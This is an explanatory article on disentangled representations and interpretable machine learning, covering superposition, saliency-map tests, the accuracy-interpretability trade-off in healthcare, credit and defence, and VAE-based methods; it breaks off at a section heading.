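# Disentangled representations and interpretable deep learning

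## Why deep models are hard to interpret, and what disentanglement proposes

A disentangled representation describes each example in a dataset with a short list of numbers, each of which changes with one meaningful property of the example and not with the others. For a photograph of a chair, one number might represent the chair's width and another the camera angle. Researchers pursue such representations because deep neural networks, usually the most accurate models for images, sound and text, compute their predictions from long lists of numbers that have no such meaning. A doctor who receives a risk score from an ordinary deep network cannot tell from its internals whether the score depends on the patient's heartbeat or on a quirk of the recording device. If the network instead produced a few readable numbers, and a simple formula turned those into the score, the doctor could at least check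 the formula.

### From input to prediction

A deep network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes many weighted sums of them and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. A common choice, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values alone. Without the nonlinear step, the whole stack would collapse into a single linear layer. The resulting list is a representation of the input, which the next layer takes in turn. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, define deep learning as the stacking of such nonlinear transformations to produce more abstract and more useful representations. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, Zeiler and Fergus inspected an image network in 2014 and found that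 early layers detected edges while deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns. A prediction head, often just one more weighted sum, turns the final representation into the diagnosis or the credit decision.

Anyone who holds the model can print every weight and every intermediate number, but these numbers seldom explain a prediction. This is partly because there are so many of them. A single layer that connects an image of 28 by 28 pixels to 100 units contains 78,400 weights, and large language models have billions. Even a much smaller network would be hard to interpret, because the effect of one input depends on the others. For example, a unit might add two inputs, subtract 1 and apply the ReLU. Raising the first input from 0 to 1 then changes nothing if the second input is 0, but raises the output by 1 if the second input is 1. The weight on the first input is the same in both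 cases, so a reader can't tell from the weight alone what the input does.

Networks also spread information over many units at once, which Bengio and colleagues consider a strength. A clustering method needs roughly one more parameter for each additional input region it distinguishes, whereas the number of regions a distributed representation can distinguish may grow exponentially. For example, ten on/off units can form 1,024 patterns, while ten cluster labels mark only ten groups. But each unit is on in half of those patterns, so its value means little without the values of the other nine.

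In some layers, the individual coordinates have no special status. Elhage, Hume and colleagues illustrate this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) with word embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words. Applying a random linear transformation to the embeddings and undoing it in the weights that follow produces a model with completely different coordinates but identical behaviour. Individual units are more likely to be meaningful in layers with a ReLU, because the function acts on each unit separately. Researchers have found units in these layers that respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve in an image, but also many polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated concepts. Elhage and colleagues report that units with one clean meaning seem rare in large language models.

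### Three concepts in two numbers

One explanation for polysemantic units is superposition: the network stores more concepts than it has units, by giving the concepts directions that are not fully separate. The case of three concepts and two units is small enough to work through by hand. If the concepts are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, which means three arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other:

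- concept A points to (1, 0)
- concept B points to (−0.5, 0.87)
- concept C points to (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer measures how active a concept is by multiplying the two unit values by the coordinates of that concept's arrow and adding the results. Suppose only A is active, at full strength, so the units hold (1, 0). The reading for A is 1, but the readings for B and C are both −0.5, although neither concept is present. Researchers call this interference. A ReLU sets both negative readings to zero, which gives the right answer.

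The scheme fails when several concepts are active at once. With A and B both active, the units hold (0.5, 0.87), and the reading for each of the two concepts is 0.5 instead of 1. With all three active, the arrows cancel and the units hold (0, 0), the same as for an empty input. But if each concept appears in one input in twenty, independently of the others, a given pair coincides only once in 400 inputs on average, so the network can represent a third concept with little loss of accuracy. The units become harder to interpret, however, because neither stands for a single concept. The first is positive for A and negative for B and C, while the second is positive for B, negative for C and zero for A.

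Training can produce such arrangements on its own. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress artificial inputs with known features into a narrower layer and then reconstruct them. With five features of varying importance and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features when all five were constantly active. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. A purely linear network gains nothing from storing more features than it has dimensions, so the nonlinearity that gives deep networks their power also makes this packing useful.

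How much of this carries over to real networks was very unclear to the experimenters themselves, and it remains unsettled. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They point to work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which polysemantic units arose even though the network had enough units for every feature. Superposition is therefore a good account of how an accurate network could become unreadable, but probably not the only one. (Sparse autoencoders, a family of methods for pulling overlapping concepts apart, grew out of this line of work.)

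### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

One alternative to an opaque network is an interpretable model, whose computation a person can follow, such as a short scoring formula or a small decision tree. Concept bottleneck models extend this approach to deep networks. The network first predicts a set of concepts that people specified in advance, then computes the outcome from those concepts. According to Barez and colleagues, such models often lose accuracy when the chosen concepts are not expressive enough.

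The alternative to using an interpretable model is to keep the opaque model and explain it afterwards with a separate procedure. An interpretable model's computation is its own explanation, but a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model and can describe it incorrectly.

Heatmaps, or saliency maps, are the most familiar kind of explanation for images. A common method measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output, then colours the pixels with the largest effect. Even an accurate map only shows where the influential pixels are. If it highlights one lung on an X-ray, the network may have used the texture of the tissue, its outline or a hospital's marker that happens to be there.

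In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues designed a test of whether such maps depend on the model at all. They randomised the network's weights, which destroys what the network has learned, and compared the maps from before and after. According to *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of explanation methods for computer vision, a method is unreliable if its map does not change. Some widely used methods failed. Nobody needs to know the true explanation to run the test, and it catches maps that would satisfy a human viewer. For example, a map that only traced the outlines of a dog would look persuasive even if the network could no longer recognise dogs. Passing the test does not prove that a method is reliable, since a map can depend on the weights and still mislead.

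*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, describes another test alongside the randomisation test. Hooker and colleagues removed the parts of the images that a method had ranked highest and retrained the model on what was left. If the ranking was right, the model's performance should fall sharply. Several methods did about as poorly as a random ranking. Later work complicated this finding, because filling the removed pixels with a fixed value can itself distort the result.

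Recent work still does not support heatmaps as a stand-alone justification. Barez and colleagues note that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. They consider the methods useful for triage, debugging and a first audit, but insufficient where someone needs to know how the model computed its answer. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) reports a negative result for heatmaps of classifiers that detect AI-made images. It limits that result to its own task, but warns that the usual measures of heatmap quality are fragile enough to make rankings of the methods untrustworthy. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) points out a more basic problem, which is that researchers do not agree on what question a heatmap should answer. "Why a husky?" and "why a husky and not a Shih Tzu?" call for different maps, and most existing measures address only the first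 question.

### Factors of variation

Disentanglement aims to shape the numbers a model computes with, rather than explain the model once it is finished. In a set of images that each show one white arrowhead on a black background, for example, the only differences might be the arrowhead's size, horizontal position and rotation. Researchers call such properties factors of variation. Moving the arrowhead changes many pixels, but three numbers are enough to describe any image in the set. William Whitney's MIT master's thesis, *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models* (2016), uses the everyday example of a light switch. Flipping it changes every pixel in a video of a room, but only one entry in a representation that records whether the lights are on.

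A latent is one number in a learned representation. The table shows two possible codes for the arrowhead, each with three latents. The disentangled code gives every factor its own latent. The entangled code stores size plus position, then position plus rotation, then size plus rotation. (The units are arbitrary.)

| Image | Size, position, rotation | Disentangled code | Entangled code |
|---|---|---|---|
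| Starting image | 1, 2, 3 | (1, 2, 3) | (3, 5, 4) |
| Larger | 2, 2, 3 | (2, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 5) |
| Moved | 1, 3, 3 | (1, 3, 3) | (4, 6, 4) |
| Turned | 1, 2, 4 | (1, 2, 4) | (3, 6, 5) |

Both codes carry the same information. Suppose the outcome to predict is twice the size. On the disentangled code, a linear prediction head needs the weights 2, 0 and 0, which show that only size matters. On the entangled code, the weights 1, −1 and 1 give the same predictions for every image, but all three latents appear to matter and no single latent represents size. Training for predictive accuracy alone therefore does not favor the readable code.

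In the usual informal definition of disentanglement, a single latent is sensitive to changes in a single factor and stays relatively constant when other factors change. *Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) traces this definition to Bengio and colleagues and illustrates it with Shape3D, a popular set of synthetic scenes with six factors: the object's size, shape and colour, the wall colour, the floor colour, and the viewing angle.

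Beyond this informal core, disentanglement has no widely accepted definition and therefore no accepted way to measure it, according to *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024). One point of dispute is the assumption, made by most methods, that the factors vary independently. This holds for the arrowhead because whoever made the images could vary each factor separately. In an example that Wang and colleagues discuss, a lamp shines on a swinging pendulum, and the lamp's position and the pendulum's angle together determine the length of the shadow. A latent for the shadow therefore cannot vary while the others stay fixed. The factors in medical and financial data probably depend on one another too.

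### From factorial codes to the variational autoencoder

The idea predates the current wave of deep learning. In 1989 Horace Barlow and co-workers studied factorial codes, which lose no information about the data and whose components are statistically independent, so that knowing one component gives no information about the others. They proposed searching for such a code by minimising the sum of the entropies (a measure of uncertainty) of its binary components. For a lossless code, that sum is never less than the entropy of the data, and equals it only when the components are independent. In 1992 Jürgen Schmidhuber recast the search as a contest in which a predictor for each component learns to predict its value from the other components, while the component learns to be as unpredictable as possible.

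Independent component analysis, a statistical technique with a similar aim, uses linear transformations in its simplest form. Bengio and colleagues doubted that a linear transformation could connect real-world factors with raw data such as pixels, and their 2013 review made disentangling an explicit goal for deep learning. They argued that light sources, shapes and materials interact in complicated ways in a photograph, and that shadows can create the illusion of edges where no object ends. But the underlying factors tend to change independently, and only a few change from one moment to the next.

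People often cannot know in advance which factors will matter for a task, and the same representation may have to serve several tasks. The review therefore recommended separating as many factors as possible while discarding as little information as practical, rather than training a network to ignore whatever is irrelevant to one task. Bengio's *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) argued that if a linear readout of a few latents recovers each factor, a new task that depends on one or two factors becomes much easier to learn. By this argument, disentanglement should improve accuracy, if it affects it at all. The review could not supply a training criterion that would produce such a representation.

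Autoencoders became the usual starting point. In an autoencoder, an encoder network compresses the input into latents and a decoder network rebuilds the input from them. Training reduces the difference between the original and the copy. With only a few latents available, the encoder has to keep what matters most for rebuilding, but nothing ties a particular latent to a particular factor. A decoder could redraw the arrowhead perfectly well from the entangled code in the table. Whitney remarks that with an ordinary autoencoder, a person has practically no chance of picturing how changing one latent would change the image.

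A variational autoencoder, or VAE, adds randomness and a penalty to an ordinary autoencoder. For each latent, the encoder gives a range of plausible values instead of a single number, and the decoder works from a value drawn at random from that range. The penalty grows as these ranges depart from a simple reference distribution, normally an independent standard bell curve for each latent. Training balances good copies against this penalty. Wang and colleagues suggest that the independence in the reference distribution may be why VAEs can disentangle at all. Plain VAEs show some ability to disentangle simple data such as handwritten digits, but they do poorly on photographs of faces or images of chairs, and researchers have responded with a series of modified penalties.

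The decoder also lets people inspect a latent by changing it, holding the others fixed and looking at how the decoded image changes, which is called a traversal. Traversals matter because a predictor built on disentangled latents is only partly interpretable. A person can read the prediction head, but the encoder is still an opaque deep network. "Risk rises with the fourth latent" is useful only if the fourth latent follows the property its label names.

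Even a perfectly disentangled latent may mean nothing to a person. Whitney imagines a model of stock prices whose most independent latent blends the public mood in the news, consumer confidence and the chance that the US Federal Reserve will raise interest rates. That blend might be the truest axis of variation in the data, but an analyst would still find three separate latents easier to use. A high disentanglement score therefore cannot show that people understand the model.

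Disentanglement's effect on accuracy needs separate evidence from its effect on how well people understand a model. Whitney claimed "little or no penalty to performance" for his methods, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) lists simpler prediction, interpretability and robustness among the field's promises. Yet a training penalty that keeps latents simple can also remove information that a prediction needs, and in a hospital, a bank or an army, that loss may turn a correct decision into a wrong one.

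## The accuracy-interpretability trade-off in healthcare, finance and defence

A hospital or bank that insists on an interpretable model rules out all models that people cannot follow, one of which might have been more accurate. The loss in accuracy is the difference in performance between the best model of any kind and the best model in an interpretable class, such as decision trees with at most five levels. Many researchers have assumed that this loss is substantial, but the measurements are less clear and depend heavily on the kind of data.

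### When interpretability should cost accuracy

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, analysed the cost with statistical learning theory. They did not try to define interpretability, since researchers disagree about it. They assumed only that someone can sort the candidate models into interpretable and uninterpretable ones without looking at the training data. Let H be the collection of all candidates, H_I the interpretable ones among them, and R(h) the probability that model h misclassifies a new case. The accuracy cost is then:

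lowest R(h) within H_I − lowest R(h) within H

This number cannot be negative, because every model in H_I also belongs to H.

In practice, developers never know which model has the lowest R(h). They pick the one with the fewest errors on a limited set of training data, and it usually does somewhat worse on new cases than the best model in the collection. Its total error is the sum of the approximation error, which is the best model's error rate on new cases, and the estimation error, which is the extra error from choosing a model based on limited data. Restricting the collection to interpretable models can't lower the approximation error, but it often reduces the estimation error because a smaller collection contains fewer models that fit the training data by accident.

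Studies compare trained models, so the loss of accuracy they measure includes both approximation error and estimation error, and can be positive, zero or negative. The table shows each case with invented error rates, listing the approximation error first and the estimation error second.

| Situation | Any model | Interpretable models only | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of data, interpretable class too simple | 10% + 0.3% = 10.3% | 13% + 0.1% = 13.1% | 2.8 points |
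| Plenty of data, interpretable class rich enough | 10% + 0.3% = 10.3% | 10.2% + 0.1% = 10.3% | 0 |
| Little data, interpretable class too simple | 10% + 6% = 16% | 13% + 1% = 14% | −2 points |

In the last row, the interpretable class is as limited as in the first. It is the more accurate choice here because the restriction cuts estimation error by 5 points and adds only 3 points of approximation error.

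The amount of training data needed to keep estimation error small depends on how flexible the collection of models is. A standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that models in the collection can label in every possible way. Straight lines that separate points on a sheet of paper have a VC dimension of 3, since they can produce all eight labellings of three points that are not on one line, but never all sixteen labellings of four points. The estimation error has an upper bound that grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of the VC dimension to the number of training examples, so four times as much data roughly halves the bound. Once the examples far outnumber the VC dimension of the full collection, the estimation error is already small, and restricting the choice to interpretable models can reduce it only slightly.

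An exception that favours black boxes is when the best unrestricted model makes almost no errors. The flexible class's estimation error may then shrink in proportion to the ratio of complexity to the number of examples, instead of the square root of that ratio. Ignoring constants, a flexible class with a complexity of 100 and 10,000 examples would have an estimation error bound of 100/10,000, or 0.01. For an interpretable class with a complexity of 25 that does make errors, the bound would be the square root of 25/10,000, or 0.05. The simpler class would then have both the larger approximation error and the weaker guarantee on estimation error.

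Interpretability can also make training harder for purely computational reasons. Consider rules of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of conditions that must all hold. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can reliably find an accurate rule of this form. But every such rule can be rewritten as an equivalent list of three-way alternatives, all of which must hold, and an efficient method can find an accurate list of this kind. If A, B and C have five conditions each, the list has 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 entries, which few people could follow.

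The analysis shows what could happen, but not how often each case occurs. It also simplifies a lot, for example by treating interpretability as a yes-or-no property that everyone agrees on. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, points out that many prediction problems have a whole set of models that perform within some small margin of the best. Choosing an interpretable model loses more accuracy than that margin only if none of the models in the set is interpretable. A developer who has trained one excellent black box has therefore not shown that interpretability reduces accuracy, because nobody may have searched the rest of the set.

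### Predicting pneumonia deaths

In the mid-1990s, a large research project in US healthcare accepted an accuracy cost on purpose. As Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount, the project trained models to predict the probability that a patient with pneumonia would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted patient features and converts the sum into a probability. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

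The project nevertheless chose logistic regression, because a less accurate method that learned readable rules had linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that had learned this pattern would recommend sending asthmatic patients home, without the treatment that had kept them alive.

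The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same asthma pattern. They knew several ways to repair this, such as retraining the network without asthmatic patients, but they worried that it might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had thought to look for. For instance, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers needed to change only one weight to correct it.

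Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets with a more flexible interpretable model. A generalised additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds the results:

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

Each curve can take any shape, so risk might stay flat until age 50 and rise steeply afterwards. A reader can inspect one graph per feature. The team also tried a version that adds terms for pairs of features, which it displayed as heat maps. The data covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died, and recorded 46 features for each. The team tested the models on 4,352 patients it had held back. It also used a much larger dataset to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table gives the AUC for both tasks.

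| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

Random forests and LogitBoost combine many small models into one that nobody can read. The additive model with pairs beat both of them on pneumonia and practically tied with LogitBoost on readmission, so it was not measurably less accurate than these competitors. The comparison did not include a new neural network, but the networks of the 1990s had scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on the pneumonia dataset, which would put them at about the same level as the additive model.

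The graphs again showed asthma lowering the risk of death, and the team could remove that term or redraw it by hand. The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana says he believes the original neural network had learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-learning program had produced no such rules. This is a reason to doubt that training a simple model on the side can adequately audit a black box, since the simple model may miss patterns that the black box uses.

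The case also shows a problem with measuring the loss of accuracy. The test patients came from the same hospitals and received the same care as the training patients, so the asthma rule improves predictions on the test set. Correcting the rule would probably make the model safer but lower its measured AUC, so comparing AUCs would make a change that benefits patients look like a loss.

Readability also has practical limits here. The model with pairs has 56 graphs, and a reader needs to know how the hospital recorded the data to interpret them. For example, the heart rate curve is flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because staff coded normal heart rates as zero, which left no patients in the dataset with a recorded value in that range.

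In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator jointly published non-binding guiding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. Under these principles, manufacturers should communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic, so a device can meet them even if nobody can state its logic.

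### Giving reasons for refusing credit

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the principal reasons, and saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The rules do not require the model itself to be interpretable, so a lender can use a black box and generate the reasons afterwards.

*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) shows how unhelpful the reasons given for a credit score can be. A consumer might be praised for using less than 30% of their available credit and told that lower is better, but also warned that having fewer than five open accounts looks risky. Each message may accurately describe part of the calculation, but the consumer cannot work out whether borrowing more or less would improve the score.

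In 2018 FICO, the company behind the main US consumer credit score, held a public competition in explainable machine learning. The data covered about 10,000 homeowners' applications for credit lines secured on their homes, with 23 features for each application. Entrants had to predict whether each borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, and to explain their predictions. About half of the borrowers fell behind.

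Chen and colleagues entered what they call a two-layer additive risk model. It first converts each feature into yes-or-no questions and awards points for each answer. One feature is a summary score from outside the lender, where higher values mean lower risk. An applicant with a value of 33 is below all four of the model's thresholds (64, 71, 76 and 81) and gets 0.782 + 0.748 + 0.595 + 0.768 points. After a fixed deduction of 1.094, the total is 1.799. An applicant with a value of 72 is below only the last two thresholds and gets a total of 0.269. The points for falling below a threshold can never be negative, so a better score never increases the estimated risk. Lenders need this property for many features, since a model without it might penalise somebody for having a longer credit history.

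The model then groups the features into ten themes, such as missed payments or length of credit history, and turns the points for each theme into a separate probability of default. A weighted combination of the ten probabilities gives the final risk. The model has the form of a small neural network, except that each feature feeds into only one theme.

The team compared its model with a range of alternatives. It ran the comparison ten times, each time training on nine tenths of the data and testing on the remaining tenth. It ran the alternatives on both the original features and the yes-or-no questions.

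| Model | Accuracy, original features | Accuracy, yes-or-no questions | AUC, yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive risk model | – | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 70.9% | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Random forest | 67.9% | 69.7% | 0.757 |
| Neural network, two layers | 68.4% | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Neural network, eight layers | 67.4% | 72.2% | 0.792 |

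The interpretable model scored highest, but it beat XGBoost by only 0.6 points, and accuracy varied by about 2 points from one test to the next, so it is fairer to call this a tie. On this dataset, how the developers represented the inputs mattered more than which model they used. The first two columns show that replacing the original features with yes-or-no questions improved the two-layer neural network by 4.7 points and logistic regression by 3.2, much more than any gain from switching from an interpretable model to a black box.

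A team from IBM won the competition with a far simpler model. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the entry consisted of two rules with three conditions each. It was 72% accurate, when the best models of any kind reached about 74%. The two rules were therefore around 2 points less accurate than the best models, while the model that takes an interactive display to explore roughly matched them. When Chen and colleagues tested the rule-learning method behind IBM's entry, it had an accuracy of 71.1% and an AUC of only 0.621. The AUC was probably low partly because a rule with a yes-or-no answer cannot rank the applicants within each group, which is a serious drawback if a lender wants to charge riskier borrowers more.

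The competition is weaker evidence about explanations than about accuracy. As Arya and colleagues understood the scoring, FICO showed data scientists the explanations without the predictions and asked them to work out what the model had predicted. Their accuracy counted for 70% of the score and their speed for 30%. This scoring rewards models that people can simulate quickly, but it is little evidence of whether a refused applicant would understand the decision. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) describes one of the tasks differently, as using the explanations to predict the test cases themselves, and objects that an uninterpretable algorithm with accurate predictions could have solved it.

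Inside banks, a separate team usually checks models before they go into use. Arya and colleagues worked with one large financial institution whose data scientists wanted answers to four questions:

- Which features matter most to the model in general?
- Which features drove a particular decision?
- What is the smallest change that would have altered the decision?
- Do similar applicants get the same decision?

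An additive model is enough to answer the first two questions directly, but for a black box the institution needed a separate post-hoc method for almost every question. Arya and colleagues also report that a major financial regulator approached them for help with its rules on explainability. Better predictions can reduce unnecessary lending risk, but banks often avoid the more accurate models because of those rules, so a legal requirement can reduce accuracy even when it isn't about accuracy.

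The European Union's AI Act classes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, so their providers will have to make them transparent enough for the lender to interpret the output. Legislators have postponed these duties to December 2027, and the corresponding duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to August 2028.

### DARPA's programme and its chart

The most familiar picture of the trade-off comes from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which ran a programme called Explainable AI (XAI) from 2017 to 2021. The programme aimed to help people who depend on systems they did not build, such as an analyst who needs to know why software has flagged some activity as suspicious. DARPA's programme page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, lists two areas of work: classification for intelligence analysis, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and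 error) for autonomous systems. The programme also aimed to give future developers a range of methods that balance performance and explainability differently.

A chart in DARPA's presentations illustrated the idea by plotting accuracy against explainability, with deep learning at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees at the explainable but inaccurate end. The chart has no units and refers to no dataset. It is a sketch of what its makers expected, although many later papers have reproduced it. Dziugaite and colleagues noted in 2020 that nobody had yet formally studied the loss of accuracy it depicts. The pneumonia and credit results contradict the sketch, at least for those datasets, because additive models were more accurate than random forests, while the sketch implies they should be much less accurate.

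DARPA planned to measure whether explainable systems are less capable than their ordinary counterparts. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review that presents the programme's evaluation framework, says the measures should also cover how well the person and the system perform together. For example, an explainable drone might be slower because it has to interact with its operator, but more likely to complete its mission.

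The programme's user studies mostly relate to the second kind of measure. According to slides from July 2021 on the National Academies website, the studies had 12,700 participants, including 1,900 who were supervised. The slides also report that letting people give advice to a self-driving system increased their trust significantly more than explanations alone. This finding is about trust, and people can trust a system more without understanding it any better.

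*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a more demanding test. Participants played a custom version of the strategy game StarCraft II alone, then with an AI helper, and then with the helper after seeing explanations of its behaviour. The researchers designed the helper to be good in some situations and bad in others. With explanations, participants predicted more accurately when it would do well and got better results in the game. The researchers found no evidence of a significant improvement without explanations. Practice may explain some of the gain if everyone went through the conditions in this order, but the result concerns performance as well as opinion.

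Other teams found the choice of explanation less clear-cut. Burnett (2021), summarising studies at Oregon State University, reports a comparison of four set-ups: heatmaps, explanations of the rewards the system expected, both, or neither. Some set-ups had significant strengths, but none was clearly best. None of these studies measures how much accuracy is lost, so they do not test the trade-off shown in the programme's best-known chart.

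US military policy has so far emphasised understanding and testing rather than requiring a particular type of model. The Department of Defense adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, one of which calls for auditable methods and data sources and for relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology. Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires rigorous testing under realistic conditions and controls that trained operators can readily understand. A black-box model could meet both sets of requirements. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

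### Interpretable models or validated ones

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, a member of Chen's team in the FICO competition, has made the best-known case against black boxes. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She argues that when the data consist of meaningful features, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones after some preprocessing, so developers have no good reason to use a black box and explain it afterwards.

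Rudin's second argument is that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the model perfectly. If it did, it would compute the same thing as the model, and the developer could use the explanation instead. So a simpler explanation must be wrong about the model in some cases, and a user who sees only the explanation does not know which ones.

This argument works against explanations that claim to imitate the whole model, but less clearly against more modest ones. Chen and colleagues themselves offer "summary-explanations", such as the statement that the model predicted default for all 594 past applicants with an average credit history under 48 months. Such a statement can be true of a black box, but it leaves out how the model arrived at its predictions, and a new applicant with the same short history could still get a different prediction.

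The main opposing view is that a model's past performance matters more than its interpretability. Fazelpour attributes a version of this view to the philosopher Alex John London, who argued in 2019 that accuracy and reliability matter more in medicine than understanding, so hospitals have little reason to give up accuracy for an interpretable model. Medicine has precedents such as aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades because they could observe its effects, before anyone knew how it worked.

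Whether validation exposes a bad rule depends on the kind of test. In the pneumonia case, the asthma rule would have passed a standard test on held-back patients, because those with asthma had received intensive care too. A clinical trial in which the model decided who went home might have caught the mistake, but patients might have died. Researchers found it by reading the model, without that risk. However, people reading a model only notice a bad rule if it looks wrong to them, so only good validation data could expose a misleading pattern that agrees with medical opinion. Interpretability therefore seems most valuable where developers cannot test a model under the conditions in which people will use it, and it is a poor substitute for testing where they can.

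Fazelpour's own objection to London is that a model's accuracy differs from the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. Suppose a black box makes 10 errors per 100 patients and an interpretable model makes 12. If doctors follow the black box, all 10 errors remain. If they understand the interpretable model well enough to catch a quarter of its errors without adding new ones, 9 remain, so the less accurate model leads to better decisions. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the assumption that doctors catch errors without adding new ones. Only experiments with people can support that assumption.

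### Tables, images and text

The pneumonia and home-loan problems both use tabular data, in which each column already means something to a person. The broadest recent comparison for such data, *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025), supports Rudin's first argument. It collected 143 papers that had tested both kinds of model on the same real data, covering 430 datasets. Neither kind was consistently better on the most commonly reported measures. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and on those with more features, though their advantage narrowed over time.

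Dziugaite and colleagues' analysis would predict this dependence on dataset size, because more data reduces the estimation error of flexible models. The comparison has some weaknesses. Most of the networks were basic, fully connected ones, and many papers left out details about the data or the size of the network. When a paper had tried several versions of a model, the reviewers used the best result, which favours whichever kind of model the researchers had tuned more.

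A study of childhood asthma in coastal Virginia shows that interpretable models can still be much less accurate on tabular data. *Learning to model pediatric asthma exacerbation from multiple risk factors* (2026) predicted medical visits for asthma attacks from measurements averaged over the preceding week. The neural network had an R² of 0.645, accounting for about 65% of the variation in visits. A generalised linear model with the same inputs had an R² 58% lower, at about 0.27, and its average error was 44% higher. But a generalised linear model allows each input only a straight-line effect before the final transformation. Additive models are also interpretable and allow curves, so they might have closed some of the gap. The accuracy lost by using the simplest interpretable model is therefore an upper limit on the loss that interpretability requires, and can be much larger than that loss.

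The accuracy gap also depends on how much effort developers put into the interpretable model. Arya and colleagues describe a semiconductor manufacturer whose engineers wanted a small decision tree to predict chip quality. The IBM team used an accurate neural network to reweight the training data, which improved the tree's performance by about 13%. Anyone who compared the network only with the first tree would have attributed the whole gap to interpretability, although better training could close part of it.

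There is much less evidence for images, signals and text. In slides for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Rudin claims that interpretable models can match black boxes in computer vision too. One approach, the prototype network, compares parts of a new image with typical parts of training images and bases its decision on the similarities. *Selecting Interpretability Techniques for Healthcare Machine Learning models* (Sierra-Botero, Molina-Taborda et al., 2024) cites a version that detects Covid-19 in chest X-rays. It was 87.27% accurate, against 88.54% for the ordinary network, or about 13 additional errors per 1,000 X-rays. The difference is small, but it comes from a single task. The model is also less interpretable than an additive model because a deep network still computes the similarities, so a doctor can see which patches of lung were matched but not which features made them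 similar.

Arya and colleagues describe a company that kept its black-box text classifier. The model sorted customer complaints into a few hundred categories with close to 95% accuracy, but staff distrusted it because they could not make sense of its mistakes. The team added a post-hoc method that shows which parts of a complaint were sufficient for the classification and which words would have changed it if added. Experts found about 80% of the explanations for misclassified complaints reasonable, compared with 40% for an earlier method. They judged whether the explanations made sense to them, and as with heatmaps, a persuasive explanation can still be wrong about the model. The example includes no accuracy figure for an interpretable alternative.

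*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), which describes the original entry by Chen's team, suggests why tabular results may not carry over to images and signals. Each of FICO's 23 features was already meaningful, so the algorithm did not have to construct a representation, and most algorithms perform about equally well under those conditions. A pixel or a single voltage reading from a heartbeat recording has no such meaning. Thousands of these values must be turned into features before an additive model or a short list of rules can be useful, and at present a deep network usually does this. Disentanglement aims to make those features as easy to interpret as the fields on a loan application.

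## How disentangled representations are learned and used for prediction

Developers usually build a disentangled predictor in two stages. They first train an encoder and a decoder on unlabelled examples, with an objective that favours latents that vary separately. Then they keep the encoder fixed and fit a prediction head, such as logistic regression, to the latents of labelled examples. Most research concerns the first stage, where most methods modify the objective of the variational autoencoder.

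### The VAE objective

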